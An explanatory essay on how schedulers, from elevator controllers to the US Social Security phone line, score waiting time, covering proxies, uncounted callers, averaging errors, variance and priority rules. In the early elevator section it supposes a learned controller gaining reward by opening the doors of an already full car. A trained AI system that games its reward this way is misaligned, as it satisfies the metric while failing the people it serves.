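# Measured and Experienced Waiting Times as Objectives for Learned Schedulers

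## What a scheduler minimises and what a person waiting feels

A scheduler is a procedure, now usually a computer program, that decides whom to serve next and with what. It might decide which elevator goes to which landing, or which call-centre agent takes which call. Engineers judge schedulers by numbers they can record, above all how long people wait, and they write or train the program to reduce such a number. Waiting time measures only the time people lose, but they may also be bored, or worried that nobody knows they are there. Psychology is needed as much as engineering to work out how closely the recorded number reflects how bad the wait is for people, and this matters more as computers get better at reducing the number.

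### One elevator bank

In an office tower with a bank of elevators, several cars serve the same floors. When someone on a landing presses the up or down button, they make what engineers call a hall call, and the scheduler has to pick a car to answer it.

Suppose two hall calls come in together, from floors 7 and 12, and each of two cars must take one. Car A, with a passenger to drop at floor 9, could reach floor 7 in 15 seconds or floor 12 in 35. Car B is empty but farther down, and would need 40 seconds or 50. If A goes to 7 and B to 12, the two people wait 15 and 50 seconds, an average of 32.5. If the cars are swapped, they wait 40 and 35 seconds, an average of 37.5. A scheduler that minimises the mean wait picks the first plan. The person on floor 12 then waits 15 seconds longer than under the second plan, and the passenger already in car A is delayed by an extra stop, which isn't counted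 in anyone's waiting time.

Engineers can write the rule for such choices by hand, for example "send the nearest car already travelling the right way". A learned controller is a scheduler whose rule a computer has fitted to data or simulation instead. The rule contains many adjustable numbers. The computer runs it through a simulated morning, scores the result, and adjusts the numbers to favour choices that went with better scores. It repeats this for as many mornings as the engineers have computing time for. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto used this method for a simulated building in the 1990s.

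The score is the reward: the number that the training raises. A penalty is a negative reward. For the elevator bank, the engineers might charge one point for every second that each person waits, so that three people waiting 20 seconds each cost 60 points. If the waits on a given morning are w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, the reward is

R = −(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

and the best possible morning, on which nobody waits at all, scores zero. The training has nothing else to go on. Whatever R leaves out has no influence on the finished rule, except where it happens to rise and fall with R.

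That makes the recorded wait a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing that matters. Proxies often work well. Most people would rather wait 20 seconds than 60, so a controller that cuts the average from 60 to 20 has probably helped them. But under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop tracking something once people put pressure on the measure to control that thing. For instance, if the clock stops when the doors open, a controller can earn reward by opening the doors of a car that is already full.

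### Why the clock came first

Engineers were working on recorded waits long before any controller learned from them. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, grew out of work at the Copenhagen Telephone Company early in the twentieth century. After the Second World War it spread to other businesses through operations research, the use of mathematics to improve how organisations run. Shuchman (1963), in *Scientific Decision Making in Business*, explains it to managers with a repair department that has one engineer. Calls come in at random, A = 7 a week on average, and the engineer can deal with S = 8 a week on average. The formula for the average wait before service is

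W = A / (S × (S − A))

which gives 7/8 of a week, or a little over four working days. If the engineer could manage nine calls a week, the same formula would give less than two days. It is easy to see why managers liked this. A modest gain in capacity more than halves the wait, and they can work that out on paper before hiring anyone.

Shuchman treats waiting as a cost to the firm, because customers who wait too long take their business elsewhere. The manager looks for the number of engineers that minimises the total of this loss and the wage bill. That total does not include the frustration of a customer who waits four days and stays loyal.

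David Maister, a writer on the management of service firms, objected to this neglect two decades later. In *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, Maister (1985) accepted that the mathematics worked but complained that hardly anyone had discussed what waiting is like, although a two-minute wait can feel like nothing or like forever. He proposed the formula S = P − E, where satisfaction (S) is what the customer perceives (P) minus what the customer expected (E). The actual length of the wait can affect satisfaction only through perception and expectation. The formula is not serious mathematics, because nobody has units for P or E, but it changes the objective from the measured wait to the customer's experience of it.

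### Four quantities in one wait

"The wait" can mean at least four things. Suppose a woman on floor 12 presses the elevator button at 8:52:00 and the doors open at 8:53:10. The *measured wait* is the time the system records between the event that starts its clock and the event that stops it, here 70 seconds. The *perceived wait* is how long she thinks she waited, which she says was two minutes. She was on her way to a job interview and kept jabbing at the button, so the *experienced cost*, how bad the wait was for her while it lasted, was high. A month later she has the job and tells a friend that the building's elevators are fine. The *remembered cost*, how bad she judges the wait to have been afterwards, is close to zero. If she had been on a different errand that morning, the measured wait would still have been 70 seconds, but the other three might all have been different.

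In *How long is too long?*, Shiomi et al. (2025) had 30 people each ride an elevator at their laboratory 48 times, without watches or phones. Cameras recorded each wait, from the press of the button to the doors standing fully open. After each ride, participants wrote down how long the wait had seemed and rated how stressful it had been from 0 to 10. Their estimates were shorter than the measured waits, the reverse of what an earlier study had found at transit stops. Estimated and measured waits were loosely correlated (0.51). A statistical model that predicted stress from the participant's estimate fitted the data better than one that used the measured wait.

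So the perceived wait may be the better guide to how a wait feels, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Participants wrote both answers on the same sheet at the same time, and someone who had just written a long estimate may have given a high stress score to match. They also rated their stress after the ride, so the ratings reflect very recent memories of how the wait felt. And they were paid to follow a printed list of floors, with no real appointments to get to.

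### The mirrors

People who write about waiting often illustrate the gap between measured and experienced waits with a story that Russell Ackoff, a pioneer of operations research, told in a 1999 book. *Ackoff's lift and Rory Sutherland's fantasy…* (Benjamin, 2020) reproduces the passage. Tenants of a large office building complain about the elevators. Consultants confirm that the average wait is too long, consider adding cars, buying faster ones or installing computer controls, and declare the problem unsolvable. A young psychologist in the personnel department thinks the real problem is boredom and suggests putting mirrors in the elevator lobbies, so that people can look at themselves and, discreetly, at each other. The complaints stop, and some of the tenants who had complained congratulate the management on the improved service.

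Richard Larson, a queue theorist at MIT, tells the story differently in *Queue Theory and Design*, an episode of the radio programme 99% Invisible. In his version, set during the building boom after the Second World War, Ackoff sends a research assistant to New York to look into complaints about 90-second waits. The assistant decides that the problem may be the complaints rather than the waits, puts floor-to-ceiling mirrors beside the elevators of one experimental building, and watches for a month. Complaints fall to nearly zero, while the delays stay the same. The story fits Larson's earlier argument in *Perspectives on Queues* (1987) that people's attitudes to a queue may depend more on other things than on the wait itself.

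These can hardly be the same event. In Ackoff's version the consultants consider computer controls, while in Larson's the elevators predate the microprocessor and many still have human operators. The idea comes from a staff psychologist in one version and a visiting researcher in the other. Patheos' *Waiting in line* (2015) quotes Ana Swanson of The Washington Post, who calls the tale the origin story of the psychology of queues and sets it in the 1950s. Gulf News' *What drives us crazy about waiting in line* credits an unnamed employee with the idea and says the story may be a parable. In a dialogue column published by INFORMS (2010), the operations-research society, one speaker says that nobody now knows who the analyst was, though some suspect a student of Ackoff's.

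The earliest printed source that later writers cite is a textbook, *Management of Service Operations*, by Sasser, Olsen and Wyckoff, which Shiomi et al. date to 1978 and Maister to 1979. In the passage that Maister quotes, guests of a "well-known hotel group" complain about slow elevators, someone suggests mirrors, and the guests' habit of checking their appearance "substantially reduced complaints, although the actual wait for the elevators was unchanged". The passage doesn't name the hotel group or mention an office tower or a psychologist, and it gives no waiting times or count of complaints before or after.

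In *do mirrors decrease perceived waiting time*, Pål GD asked an online forum in 2016 whether the story was true. The answer traced it back only to the textbook by Sasser and colleagues. Another user pointed out that this settled little, since Sasser and colleagues might have known the case at first hand or might have been repeating an urban legend. An older printed version may exist, since many people place the events in the 1950s.

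None of these versions of the story rests on a measured case. Larson's is the most detailed, but he gave it from memory decades later, and it covers one building over one month, with no second building for comparison. The story may be a teaching example that picked up numbers as people retold it. The mirrors illustrate almost too neatly a point that Ackoff had been making in general terms for years. In an essay that Shuchman reprinted in 1963, Ackoff wrote that clients seldom give analysts a finished problem, and that analysts have to extract it from reported symptoms.

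Maister reports a similar effect at a walk-in clinic he studied. The clinic began to have a nurse meet each patient on arrival and take down the symptoms. Patients waited just as long as before for treatment, yet in surveys they were pleased with the "reduced waiting times". Maister gives no figures here either, but this account is firsthand.

### Did the service improve?

Grant that the mirrors worked as advertised. The waits hold at 90 seconds and nobody complains any more.

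On one view, mirrors do not reduce the harm of waiting, because the harm is the time it takes. If 500 people each wait 90 seconds twice a day, they lose 25 hours a day between them, with or without mirrors. Someone who misses the 5:40 train because of the wait misses it however pleasant the lobby was. The tenants who congratulated the management were wrong to think the elevators were faster, and the management took credit for an improvement it had not made. Someone who holds this view can agree that mirrors make the lobby nicer, as a better carpet would, but would count that benefit separately from any reduction in waiting.

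On the other view, the service did improve, because the harm of a wait lies in how it feels. The 25-hour total is misleading because it adds up waits of 90 seconds, and few people could have done anything with theirs. Larson remarks on 99% Invisible that visitors to Disney's parks can be happy waiting forty minutes for a four-minute ride, which is hard to explain if lost time is the only harm. A man who straightens his tie in front of the mirror would otherwise have done it upstairs, so the mirror saves him some time. This example is awkward for both views, since the time saved is real but doesn't appear in the elevator's log.

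Anyone who counts only waiting time must prefer a 60-second wait in a dark, silent lobby to a 65-second wait in a comfortable one. If only the feeling counts, there is no reason to prefer a faster elevator to a convincing false belief that the elevator is faster. Most people will want to give some weight to both time and feeling, but they can't work out how much from the log or the mirror story. Part of the disagreement is factual and depends on what people would have done with the time. The rest is about whether something can be bad for a person who doesn't mind it, which measurements in lobbies can't settle.

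The tenants' silence is poor evidence for either side. They may have stopped complaining because the wait had become less dull, because they took the mirrors as a sign that somebody had listened, or because they had given up. The number of complaints is also a proxy. A controller trained on the measured wait gets the same score whether or not the lobby has mirrors. If the building is scored on complaints instead, mirrors can improve the score as much as faster elevators can, but so can leaving the complaints line unanswered, since fewer complaints are then recorded.

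## When the clock runs and who is counted

A log can misstate how long people waited, quite apart from how the wait felt to them. The clock may cover only part of the wait, the log may omit some of the people who waited, and the average may be taken over buses or calls when it should be taken over people. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits to about 75 million people, and its national telephone line shows how large these errors can be. The details are public because a political dispute over the line's waiting times led to an audit.

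### A two-hour wait recorded as zero

The Social Security Administration's main telephone measure is average speed of answer, which its Office of the Inspector General explains in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The clock starts when a caller, after going through an automated menu, asks for an employee and joins the queue. If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system announces it and offers a callback. For a caller who stays on the line, the clock runs until an employee picks up. For a caller who accepts the first callback offer, the agency records a wait of zero, however long the callback takes to come. If a caller holds for ten minutes and then accepts a later offer, the agency records ten minutes.

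Suppose ten people call. Three hold for 60 minutes each, and seven accept a callback, which comes after 110 minutes. The average speed of answer is (3 × 60 + 7 × 0) / 10, or 18 minutes, though nobody reaches an employee in under an hour. If two of the three people on hold instead take a callback and also wait 110 minutes, the average speed of answer drops to 6 minutes, while the average time to reach an employee rises from 95 minutes to 105.

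The real proportions are close to these. In fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had stayed on the line, and 23.8 million callers received a callback. These are the averages, in minutes, for the first month of that year, the worst month and the last:

| Month | Average speed of answer | Wait of callers who held | Wait for a callback |
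|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 13 | 51 | 109 |
| January 2025 | 30 | 100 | 152 |
| September 2025 | 7 | 19 | 62 |

An average of two groups normally lies somewhere between them. Here it lies well below both, because of the zeros.

For the year as a whole, Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* gives averages of 59 minutes on hold and 111 minutes to a callback, against a reported 15.9. With calls in millions, the mean elapsed wait of the people whom employees served, from joining the queue to speaking with someone, was therefore about

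(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 111) / (9.3 + 23.8) ≈ 96 minutes

The annual averages in the audit's appendix are slightly lower, at 15 minutes for average speed of answer and 108.6 minutes for a callback. They provide a check that doesn't need the hold figure, because average speed of answer already includes the time on hold, spread over all answered calls. The check only has to add the time people spent waiting for callbacks. Callbacks made up 72% of the calls, which gives 15 + 0.72 × 108.6, or about 93 minutes. On either calculation, the average caller took roughly an hour and a half to reach an employee, about six times the reported figure.

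The auditors had apparently made a similar calculation. Common Dreams quotes a Washington Post report that an unpublished draft of the audit included a "total wait time" averaging between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025. The figure was removed after the agency reviewed the draft. Applying the 72% share to single months gives about 52 minutes for September and 139 minutes for January, so the deleted range looks about right.

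The clock also misses some time at each end. Between May and September 2025, callers spent an average of 2.6 minutes in the automated menu, which the agency doesn't count. The clock stops when an employee picks up, whether or not that employee can help, and a caller who has to ring again the next day starts a new wait at zero. Government Executive's *Bisignano deflects customer service questions in congressional testimony* (2026) reports that at a hearing in June 2026, Representative Gwen Moore complained that staff the agency had moved from its local offices to the phones might not have the answers.

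### Is waiting for a callback waiting?

The agency replies that someone who has accepted a callback is not actively waiting on hold. This has some merit, since a person waiting an hour for a callback can cook dinner or go back to work, which is hard to do while on hold. Most people who reached an employee had taken the callback, so presumably many of them preferred it.

But they still had to wait. As Kathleen Romig of the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities said in Axios' *Social Security Administration announces reduced phone, in-person wait times* (2025), "You're just waiting in a different way." The caller has to keep the phone close by, since the system stops calling after three unanswered attempts. The agency doesn't tell people how long the callback will take, and it cancels any callback that employees haven't got to by the end of the day.

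The callbacks also took much longer than the holds, even though callers supposedly keep their place in the queue. Part of this gap may arise because the system offers callbacks only when the expected wait exceeds five minutes, so the quickest calls are all holds. People are also probably more willing to accept a callback when the queue is long.

The disagreement can be described with a weight, w, for how bad a minute of waiting for a callback is compared with a minute on hold. By the audit's annual figures, the average caller's wait was equivalent to 15 + 78w minutes on hold. The agency's published figure of 15 minutes is right if w is zero, which would mean that callers don't care whether the phone rings in five minutes or in two hours. If w is 1, the total is 93 minutes. Even if w is 0.2, it is about 31 minutes, about twice what the agency reported. The phone records can't supply w, because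 it depends on what people could do while they waited and how much the uncertainty bothered them.

### Accurate figures and a better service

The SSA Office of the Inspector General recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's data and concluded that the agency's published metrics were accurate and that service had improved during the year. Both conclusions are compatible with everything above. "Accurate" here means that the agency had applied its own formula correctly. The result can be mistaken for the time it takes to reach a person, and the agency encouraged this mistake when it wrote in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) that it had cut the "average wait time" from 30 minutes to 7.

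The other measures improved too. Starting from January 2025 makes the improvement look larger, because a new law on benefits had brought a surge of calls, but waits also fell between October 2024 and September 2025. Over that period, the average hold fell from 51 minutes to 19, the average callback wait from 109 minutes to 62, and abandoned calls from 1.6 million a month to 911,000. The auditors credit a new telephone system and the transfer of staff from local offices. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 local office employees a day to the national line, and average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5. The auditors didn't examine whether people visiting the local offices waited longer as a result.

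Sources also disagree about when the agency began counting callbacks as zero. Government Executive reports that the new commissioner, Frank Bisignano, changed the method in the summer of 2025. The agency told Axios that it used its traditional methodology, and the only changes the audit records that summer are in which figures the agency published. The October 2024 figures support the agency's account, because an average of 13 minutes, when those who held waited 51, makes sense only if callbacks already counted as zero, unless the agency recalculated that month's figure later. The agency clearly did remove hold and callback times from its website. A spokesman told USA Today (2025) that the update was meant to "reflect the real-life experiences of the people we serve".

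Average speed of answer has since become a formal target. In its *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027*, the Social Security Administration aims for 6 minutes in fiscal year 2026 and 3 in 2027. The agency reported 5.6 minutes for 2026, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). In an August press release, the Social Security Administration (2026) gave an average of 0.6 minutes for July.

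Much of this is probably real. According to a table that the Social Security Administration attached to a letter to Senator Susan Collins, employees served 22.9 million callers between October 2025 and April 2026, up from 17.5 million a year earlier. The share of calls answered rose from 48% to 75%. But the table has no hold or callback times for the national line, so nobody can repeat the calculation that gave 93 minutes for 2025. Managers can lower average speed of answer by answering sooner or by persuading more callers to take the first callback offer, as in the example of the ten callers, and the published number doesn't separate the two.

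### People who never reach the average

The figures so far cover only calls that an employee answered. About 25 million calls in fiscal year 2025 ended without any service, and the SSA Office of the Inspector General notes that the agency's wait times exclude them. The agency classed 21.3 million of these calls as abandoned, a category that includes callers who hung up while on hold, callers who missed their callback, and callbacks that the agency itself cancelled at the end of the day. Most of the remaining calls reached a message saying that the lines were full.

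Leaving out people who give up makes a queue look faster than it is. Suppose six people call an office at noon, and its one employee takes ten minutes over each call. If everyone stays on the line, they wait 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, an average of 25. But suppose nobody will hold for more than 25 minutes. The employee serves the first three callers, who wait an average of 10 minutes, and has nothing to do after 12:30. The other three hang up after 25 minutes without being served. The average wait of those served has fallen from 25 minutes to 10, although the office answered nobody any sooner and served half as many people.

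Abandonment can also shorten waits for other people. If only the third caller hangs up, after 15 minutes, the three callers behind each reach the employee ten minutes earlier. The average wait for those served falls to 20 minutes, and this time part of the fall occurs because people still in the queue wait less. An average of completed waits does not separate this gain from the effect of leaving out callers who hang up.

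Including the people who hung up, with the time they had waited by then, still understates the wait. In the example where three people give up, this brings the average to 17.5 minutes, still well short of 25. The SSA's callers gave up after 22 to 38 minutes on average, depending on the month. If 30 minutes is typical, averaging in the 21.3 million abandoned calls would cut the mean elapsed wait from 93 minutes to about 68, because each abandoned call would count as a short wait. Statisticians would instead treat a caller who leaves after 30 minutes as having a wait of *at least* 30 minutes, and estimate the rest from callers who stayed on longer. This works only if the people who hang up would otherwise have waited about as long as those who stay.

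Callers who get the full-lines message are harder to account for because they have no queueing time. SSA callers got this message at an average rate of about 6% over the year, but the rate reached 29.4% in March 2025. That month, average speed of answer fell from 26.1 minutes to 19.7. Turning callers away may explain part of the fall, since it shortens the queue for everyone else, but the line also served more people in March than in any other month. Callers who abandoned the queue in March had waited 38 minutes on average, the highest monthly average of the year.

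Scotty Davis, a 66-year-old from Maine, was not counted in the 2025 average speed of answer. Luhby's *Social Security says agents answer the toll-free phone line in 8 minutes* reports that Davis called at least half a dozen times about a retirement application and spent roughly six hours on the phone. Davis held for at least half an hour on four calls and much longer on two, hung up each time, and never received the one callback he requested. He eventually queued outside a local office from seven in the morning, and an employee there fixed the problem within five minutes. If Davis had called again and got through after two minutes, the log would have recorded a two-minute wait and none of the earlier hours.

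Some calls end without the caller hanging up. Staff in Senator Elizabeth Warren's office made more than 50 test calls and found that over half never reached a person, mostly because the line dropped them while they were on hold. The calls that did get through took an average of 102 minutes. The sample is small, and the staff may have called when waits were unusually long, since the audit's average for callers who held that June was 64.5 minutes. The audit doesn't show how often the line drops callers, because the agency doesn't count dropped calls separately.

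People served by the automated system are missing in another way. They never join the queue for an employee, so they have no wait to record, but the agency counts them as served. The SSA Office of the Inspector General puts their number at 34.7 million in fiscal year 2025, slightly more than half of everyone the line served. Calls served by automation rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million, which more than accounts for the 65% rise in callers served that the agency advertises. The agency doesn't offer its post-call survey to callers who deal only with the automated system. In that survey, 87% of those who answered the question said that the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but all of them had spoken with an employee. The agency collects views on its automated services through a general form on its website, which callers have to seek out.

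### Averages over buses instead of passengers

An average wait can mislead if it counts hall calls instead of people, even when the log records every wait in full. Suppose one person on floor 3 waits 10 seconds for an elevator, while nine people wait 60 seconds in the lobby, where one of them has pressed the button. The mean wait is 35 seconds per hall call but 55 seconds per person. The controller registers only the two button presses, so it would have to estimate how many people are waiting at each floor to calculate the mean per person.

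The two sets of annual figures for the SSA's phone line probably differ for a similar reason. Nextgov reports an average speed of answer of 15.9 minutes, while the agency and its auditors report 15. The audit's twelve monthly figures average 16.0 with each month weighted equally. But employees answered about 3.1 million calls a month from May to September 2025, when waits were short, and only about 2.5 million a month before that. Weighting each call equally, which is the proper method, lowers the average to about 15.

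With buses the error usually goes the other way. Suppose a company promises a bus every 10 minutes, and the gaps between its buses alternate between 2 and 18 minutes. The average gap is 10 minutes, as promised, but passengers who turn up at random wait 8.2 minutes on average, rather than the 5 they might expect, because nine in ten of them arrive during a long gap.

To get this result in general, call the gap between buses H, and suppose that passengers reach the stop at a steady rate of r a minute, without looking at a timetable. During a gap of length H, rH passengers arrive. Some have just missed a bus and others are just in time for the next one, so on average they wait H/2. Between them they wait rH × H/2, or rH²/2 minutes. Writing E[·] for the average over all gaps, the total waiting per gap is rE[H²]/2 and the number of passengers per gap is rE[H]. Dividing the first by the second,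 r cancels:

mean wait = E[H²] / (2E[H])

For gaps of 2 and 18 minutes, E[H²] is (4 + 324)/2 = 164 and E[H] is 10, so the mean wait is 164/(2 × 10) = 8.2 minutes. Squaring H gives long gaps more weight because more passengers arrive during them and each waits longer on average.

The same formula can be written with the variance of the gaps, the average squared distance from their mean:

mean wait = E[H]/2 + Var(H) / (2E[H])

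The first term is the five minutes a passenger would expect from the timetable. The second is the extra wait caused by irregular buses, here 64/20 = 3.2 minutes. If the buses came completely at random, with no bus affecting when the next one arrived, the variance would equal the square of the average gap, and the mean wait would be ten minutes, twice what the passenger would expect.

The formula assumes that everyone can board the first bus. But the bus that ends an 18-minute gap has nine times as many people to pick up as the one that ends a 2-minute gap. If it fills up and leaves some behind, the mean wait is longer than 8.2 minutes. The formula also assumes that people arrive without knowing when the bus is due. A passenger who tracks the bus on a phone and leaves home at the right moment spends less time at the stop, but may spend more time at home checking the phone.

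If a dispatcher held every early bus for eight minutes, so that all the gaps became ten minutes, the mean wait at the stop would fall from 8.2 minutes to 5 without any extra buses. The average gap would still be ten minutes, so a controller rewarded on the average gap would get no extra reward for holding the buses. Passengers already on a held bus would also lose eight minutes, which the waiting time at the stop doesn't include.

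## Turning many waits into one score

Suppose a building's log avoids all these errors and records every person's wait from arrival until the doors open. To compare two plans, the scheduler still has to turn each plan's waits into a single score, and the formula affects which one it chooses.

Suppose four people are waiting for elevators. Under an even plan, each waits 20 seconds. Under a lopsided plan, three wait 4 seconds and the fourth waits 60. The mean wait is 20 seconds under the even plan and 18 under the lopsided one, so a scheduler that minimises the mean picks the lopsided plan. That plan saves three people 16 seconds each and makes the fourth wait 40 seconds longer, which reduces the total wait by 8 seconds.

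Many engineers square each wait before averaging. The even plan then scores 400. The lopsided plan scores (16 + 16 + 16 + 3,600)/4 = 912, nearly all of it from the fourth person's wait, so the scheduler picks the even plan.

Whether that is the better choice depends partly on whether the same person always gets the long wait. If the same four people ride every day and take turns at it, each of them waits 72 seconds over four days under the lopsided plan and 80 under the even one. Since they all save time, they have reason to complain only if a minute's wait is bad out of proportion to its length. But if the long wait always falls on the woman on floor 12, she can object that she waits longer so that the others can wait less, even if each second is no worse for her than the last. A squared score helps in both cases, for different reasons, but it may penalize long waits too much or too little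 in either.

### Mean, variance and mean square

The mean square depends on the variance of the waits, much as the mean wait for a bus depended on the variance of the gaps. Write m for the mean wait and d for the difference between one person's wait and m. That person's squared wait is

(m + d)² = m² + 2md + d²

The differences average to zero over everyone, so the middle term vanishes. The average of d² is the variance, which leaves

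mean square = m² + variance

For the lopsided plan, the mean square is the squared mean plus the variance, or 18² + 588 = 912. A scheduler can therefore lower the mean square by making waits shorter or more equal. Variance alone would be a poor objective, because it is zero even when everybody waits an hour.

Squaring the waits also fixes the trade-off between a shorter mean wait and more equal waits. When the mean is 20 seconds, cutting it to 19 lowers the score by 39, so the scheduler will add a second to everyone's wait if that reduces the variance by slightly more than 39. Engineers who want a different trade-off can score the mean plus a chosen multiple of the variance.

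### The order of the queue

Changing the order of a queue can change the variance of the waits without affecting the mean at all. Suppose one clerk takes ten minutes over each customer, and compare serving people in order of arrival with always calling the latest arrival:

| Customer | Arrives | Wait if first come, first served | Wait if last come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12:00 | 0 min | 0 min |
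| Ben | 12:01 | 9 min | 29 min |
| Cal | 12:09 | 11 min | 1 min |
| Dee | 12:19 | 11 min | 1 min |

Both orders give the same mean wait, 7.75 minutes, because the clerk starts on a new customer at 12:00, 12:10, 12:20 and 12:30 either way. The total wait is the sum of those starting times minus the sum of the arrival times, so it doesn't depend on who is served at which time. But the variance of the waits is about 21 in order of arrival and 151 in the reverse order.

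Order of arrival gives the smaller variance because of how squared waits add up. Suppose two customers arrive at times a₁ < a₂ and can start at two later times s₁ < s₂. Giving the later arrival the earlier start raises the sum of their squared waits by 2(s₂ − s₁)(a₂ − a₁), which is always positive. Any queue that isn't in order of arrival contains such a pair, so swapping their starting times lowers the mean square.

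The British mathematician John Kingman proved a general version of this in 1962. In *The general N server finite queue*, Kapadia restates Kingman's result that every queue order gives the same mean wait, and first come, first served gives the smallest variance. This holds if no server sits idle while someone is waiting, the queue keeps emptying from time to time, and arrivals are independent of service times. The scheduler also must not choose customers by how long they will take. If a one-minute customer and a ten-minute customer arrive together, serving the one-minute customer first causes one minute of waiting instead of ten, which lowers the mean.

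At the other extreme, *A Bound on the Variance of the Waiting Time* (2011) proves that last come, first served gives the largest variance of any order. The difference from first come, first served is large in a busy queue. For one server with random arrivals and random service times averaging a minute, busy 90% of the time, the standard formulas give a mean wait of 9 minutes in both orders, so the mean alone cannot distinguish them. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 10 minutes for first come, first served and 41 for last come, first served.

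Whether it is best to serve people in order of arrival depends on how cost grows during a wait. A cost curve is convex if each extra minute hurts more than the one before, as when cost is the square of the wait, and concave if each extra minute hurts less. *From FIFO to LIFO* (1996) cites a 1977 proof by Oldrich Vasicek that first come, first served has the lowest expected cost for any convex curve, among orders that leave the times of departure unchanged. It adds that last come, first served is best for concave curves. If people minded each further minute less, the efficient policy would therefore be to keep serving newcomers ahead of the person who had waited longest. Most people would object to being overtaken like that, but a cost that depends only on the length of the wait does not include that objection.

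### Different customers, different costs

Callers to a help line differ in how long they take to serve and in how much a delay harms them. Suppose password resets take 2 minutes on average, and each minute of delay counts as 1 point of harm. Billing disputes take 10 minutes on average, and each minute of delay counts as 2 points. If one of each is waiting, taking the reset first delays the billing caller by 2 minutes and adds 4 points, while taking the billing call first delays the reset caller by 10 minutes and adds 10 points. The reset should go first, even though each minute of delay harms the billing caller more.

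The cμ rule makes this choice by multiplying c, the cost of another minute's delay, by μ, the number of calls an agent can finish per minute. Resets score 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 and billing disputes score 2 × 1/10 = 0.2, so resets go first. Under fairly mild conditions, the rule minimises the total cost when that cost is linear, so that every minute of delay costs the same as the last. But its priorities never change, so if resets keep coming in, a billing caller may wait all afternoon while agents help people who rang a moment ago.

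Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, let c grow during the wait. Write Cₖ(t) for the total cost of a delay of length t to someone in class k, and cₖ(t) for its slope, which is the cost of a moment's further delay. Whenever an agent becomes free, the generalised cμ rule takes the longest-waiting person in each class, who has waited aₖ so far, and computes

index = μₖ × cₖ(aₖ)

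The agent serves whoever has the highest index. If the costs are linear, the slopes are constant and this is the same as the old rule. Suppose instead the cost is t² for a reset and 2t² for a billing dispute. The slopes are 2t and 4t, so the index is (1/2) × 2a = a for a reset and (1/10) × 4a = 0.4a for a billing dispute. A billing caller then goes first after waiting more than two and a half times as long as the reset caller. For example, someone who has waited ten minutes about a bill goes ahead of anyone who has waited less than four minutes for a password reset. If the two classes had the same service time and the same cost curve, the rule would reduce to first come, first served.

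The rule is greedy, in that it chooses the largest immediate saving. During a short spell of work, the chance of finishing a call is proportional to μ and the saving from finishing it is proportional to the slope, so the index multiplies the two. Van Mieghem proved that for convex costs the rule comes close to the best possible schedule when the system runs near full capacity. The proof covers several identical servers and arrival rates that change over time, and the rule needs no forecast of arrivals.

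With capacity to spare, greed can be expensive. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule*, give the example of jobs that cost nothing until a deadline and a great deal afterwards. Their slope is zero before the deadline, so the generalised cμ rule gives them priority only once they are late. Li and colleagues propose evaluating the slope some way into the future instead, using the index

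μₖ × E[cₖ(a + X)]

where E again denotes an average and X is a random time with mean 1/(μₖ − λₖ), λₖ being the rate at which class k arrives. If agents can finish 30 resets an hour and 24 arrive, the rule looks ten minutes ahead on average. If only 12 arrive, it looks a little over three minutes ahead. In simulations with deadlines this lowered costs substantially. With smooth polynomial costs and two classes of job, it beat the older rule only negligibly, although the gap was noticeable in a test with three classes. *Dynamic scheduling with convex delay costs revisited* also reports a forward-looking index that did systematically better than the generalised cμ rule in simulation. So the greedy rule is a reasonable approximation for squared costs, but a poor one for a target such as answering within 20 seconds.

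Both rules assume that waiting doesn't change how long a customer takes to serve. In hospitals it often does, because patients who wait longer for a bed may need it for longer. Dong, Görgülü and Sarhangian (2025), in *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown*, show that such a system can get stuck because long queues lengthen stays, which keeps the queues long. A scheduler may then need to give up some immediate reduction in waiting to avoid that state. In their case study of admissions to rehabilitation care, a policy that accounted for this cut the average wait by 2.5 days compared with the historical average, and by nearly 11 days compared with first come, first served.

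### Squared waits in elevators

Elevator engineers have used squared waits since at least the 1970s. In *Group supervisory system of elevator cars*, a patent application that Mitsubishi Electric first filed in 1977, Umeda, Kamohara and colleagues objected that existing controllers treated the "fretful sensation" of waiting as proportional to time. They suggested a score such as (t/10)², which gives 4 points for a 20-second wait and 36 for a 60-second one. In their example, a six-storey building has three cars and a new call comes from floor 5. Minimising the plain sum of waits sends car B and leaves one caller waiting 78 seconds. Their score, which adds a squared term to the plain wait, sends car A instead.

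Brand and Nikovski (2004), two researchers at the company's American laboratory, later noted in *Risk-Averse Group Elevator Scheduling* that anyone who minimises the mean wait assumes dissatisfaction is proportional to waiting time. Under that assumption, passengers who wait twice as long are twice as dissatisfied. Brand and Nikovski thought it more plausible that dissatisfaction grows faster than the wait.

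They also found a mistake in the way many controllers squared waits. In most buildings, the controller doesn't know where people are going until they step in and press a button. When it assigns a car, it is therefore choosing between uncertain waits. Suppose car A will certainly reach a landing in 30 seconds. Car B has to pick someone up on the way, and will arrive in 10 seconds with probability 3/4 or in 70 seconds with probability 1/4, depending on where that passenger goes. Car B's expected wait is 25 seconds, and squaring this gives 625, against 900 for car A. But the average of its squared waits is

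(3/4) × 10² + (1/4) × 70² = 1,300

A controller that squares the expected wait sends car B, while one that minimises the expected squared wait sends car A. For car B, the expected squared wait exceeds the square of the expected wait by 675, which is the variance that the first controller leaves out. Engineers wrongly used the square of the expected wait because it was easy to compute. The usual method assumed one likely destination for each waiting passenger and timed the car along the resulting route, which gave a single predicted wait with no variance.

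The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of people waiting, so Brand and Nikovski average over the routes without listing them. They divide the trip into states, such as a car leaving floor 9 upwards with two people aboard, and work backwards from the end. The time still to wait depends only on the present state, not on how the car got there, so a computer can calculate it once for each state and reuse the result.

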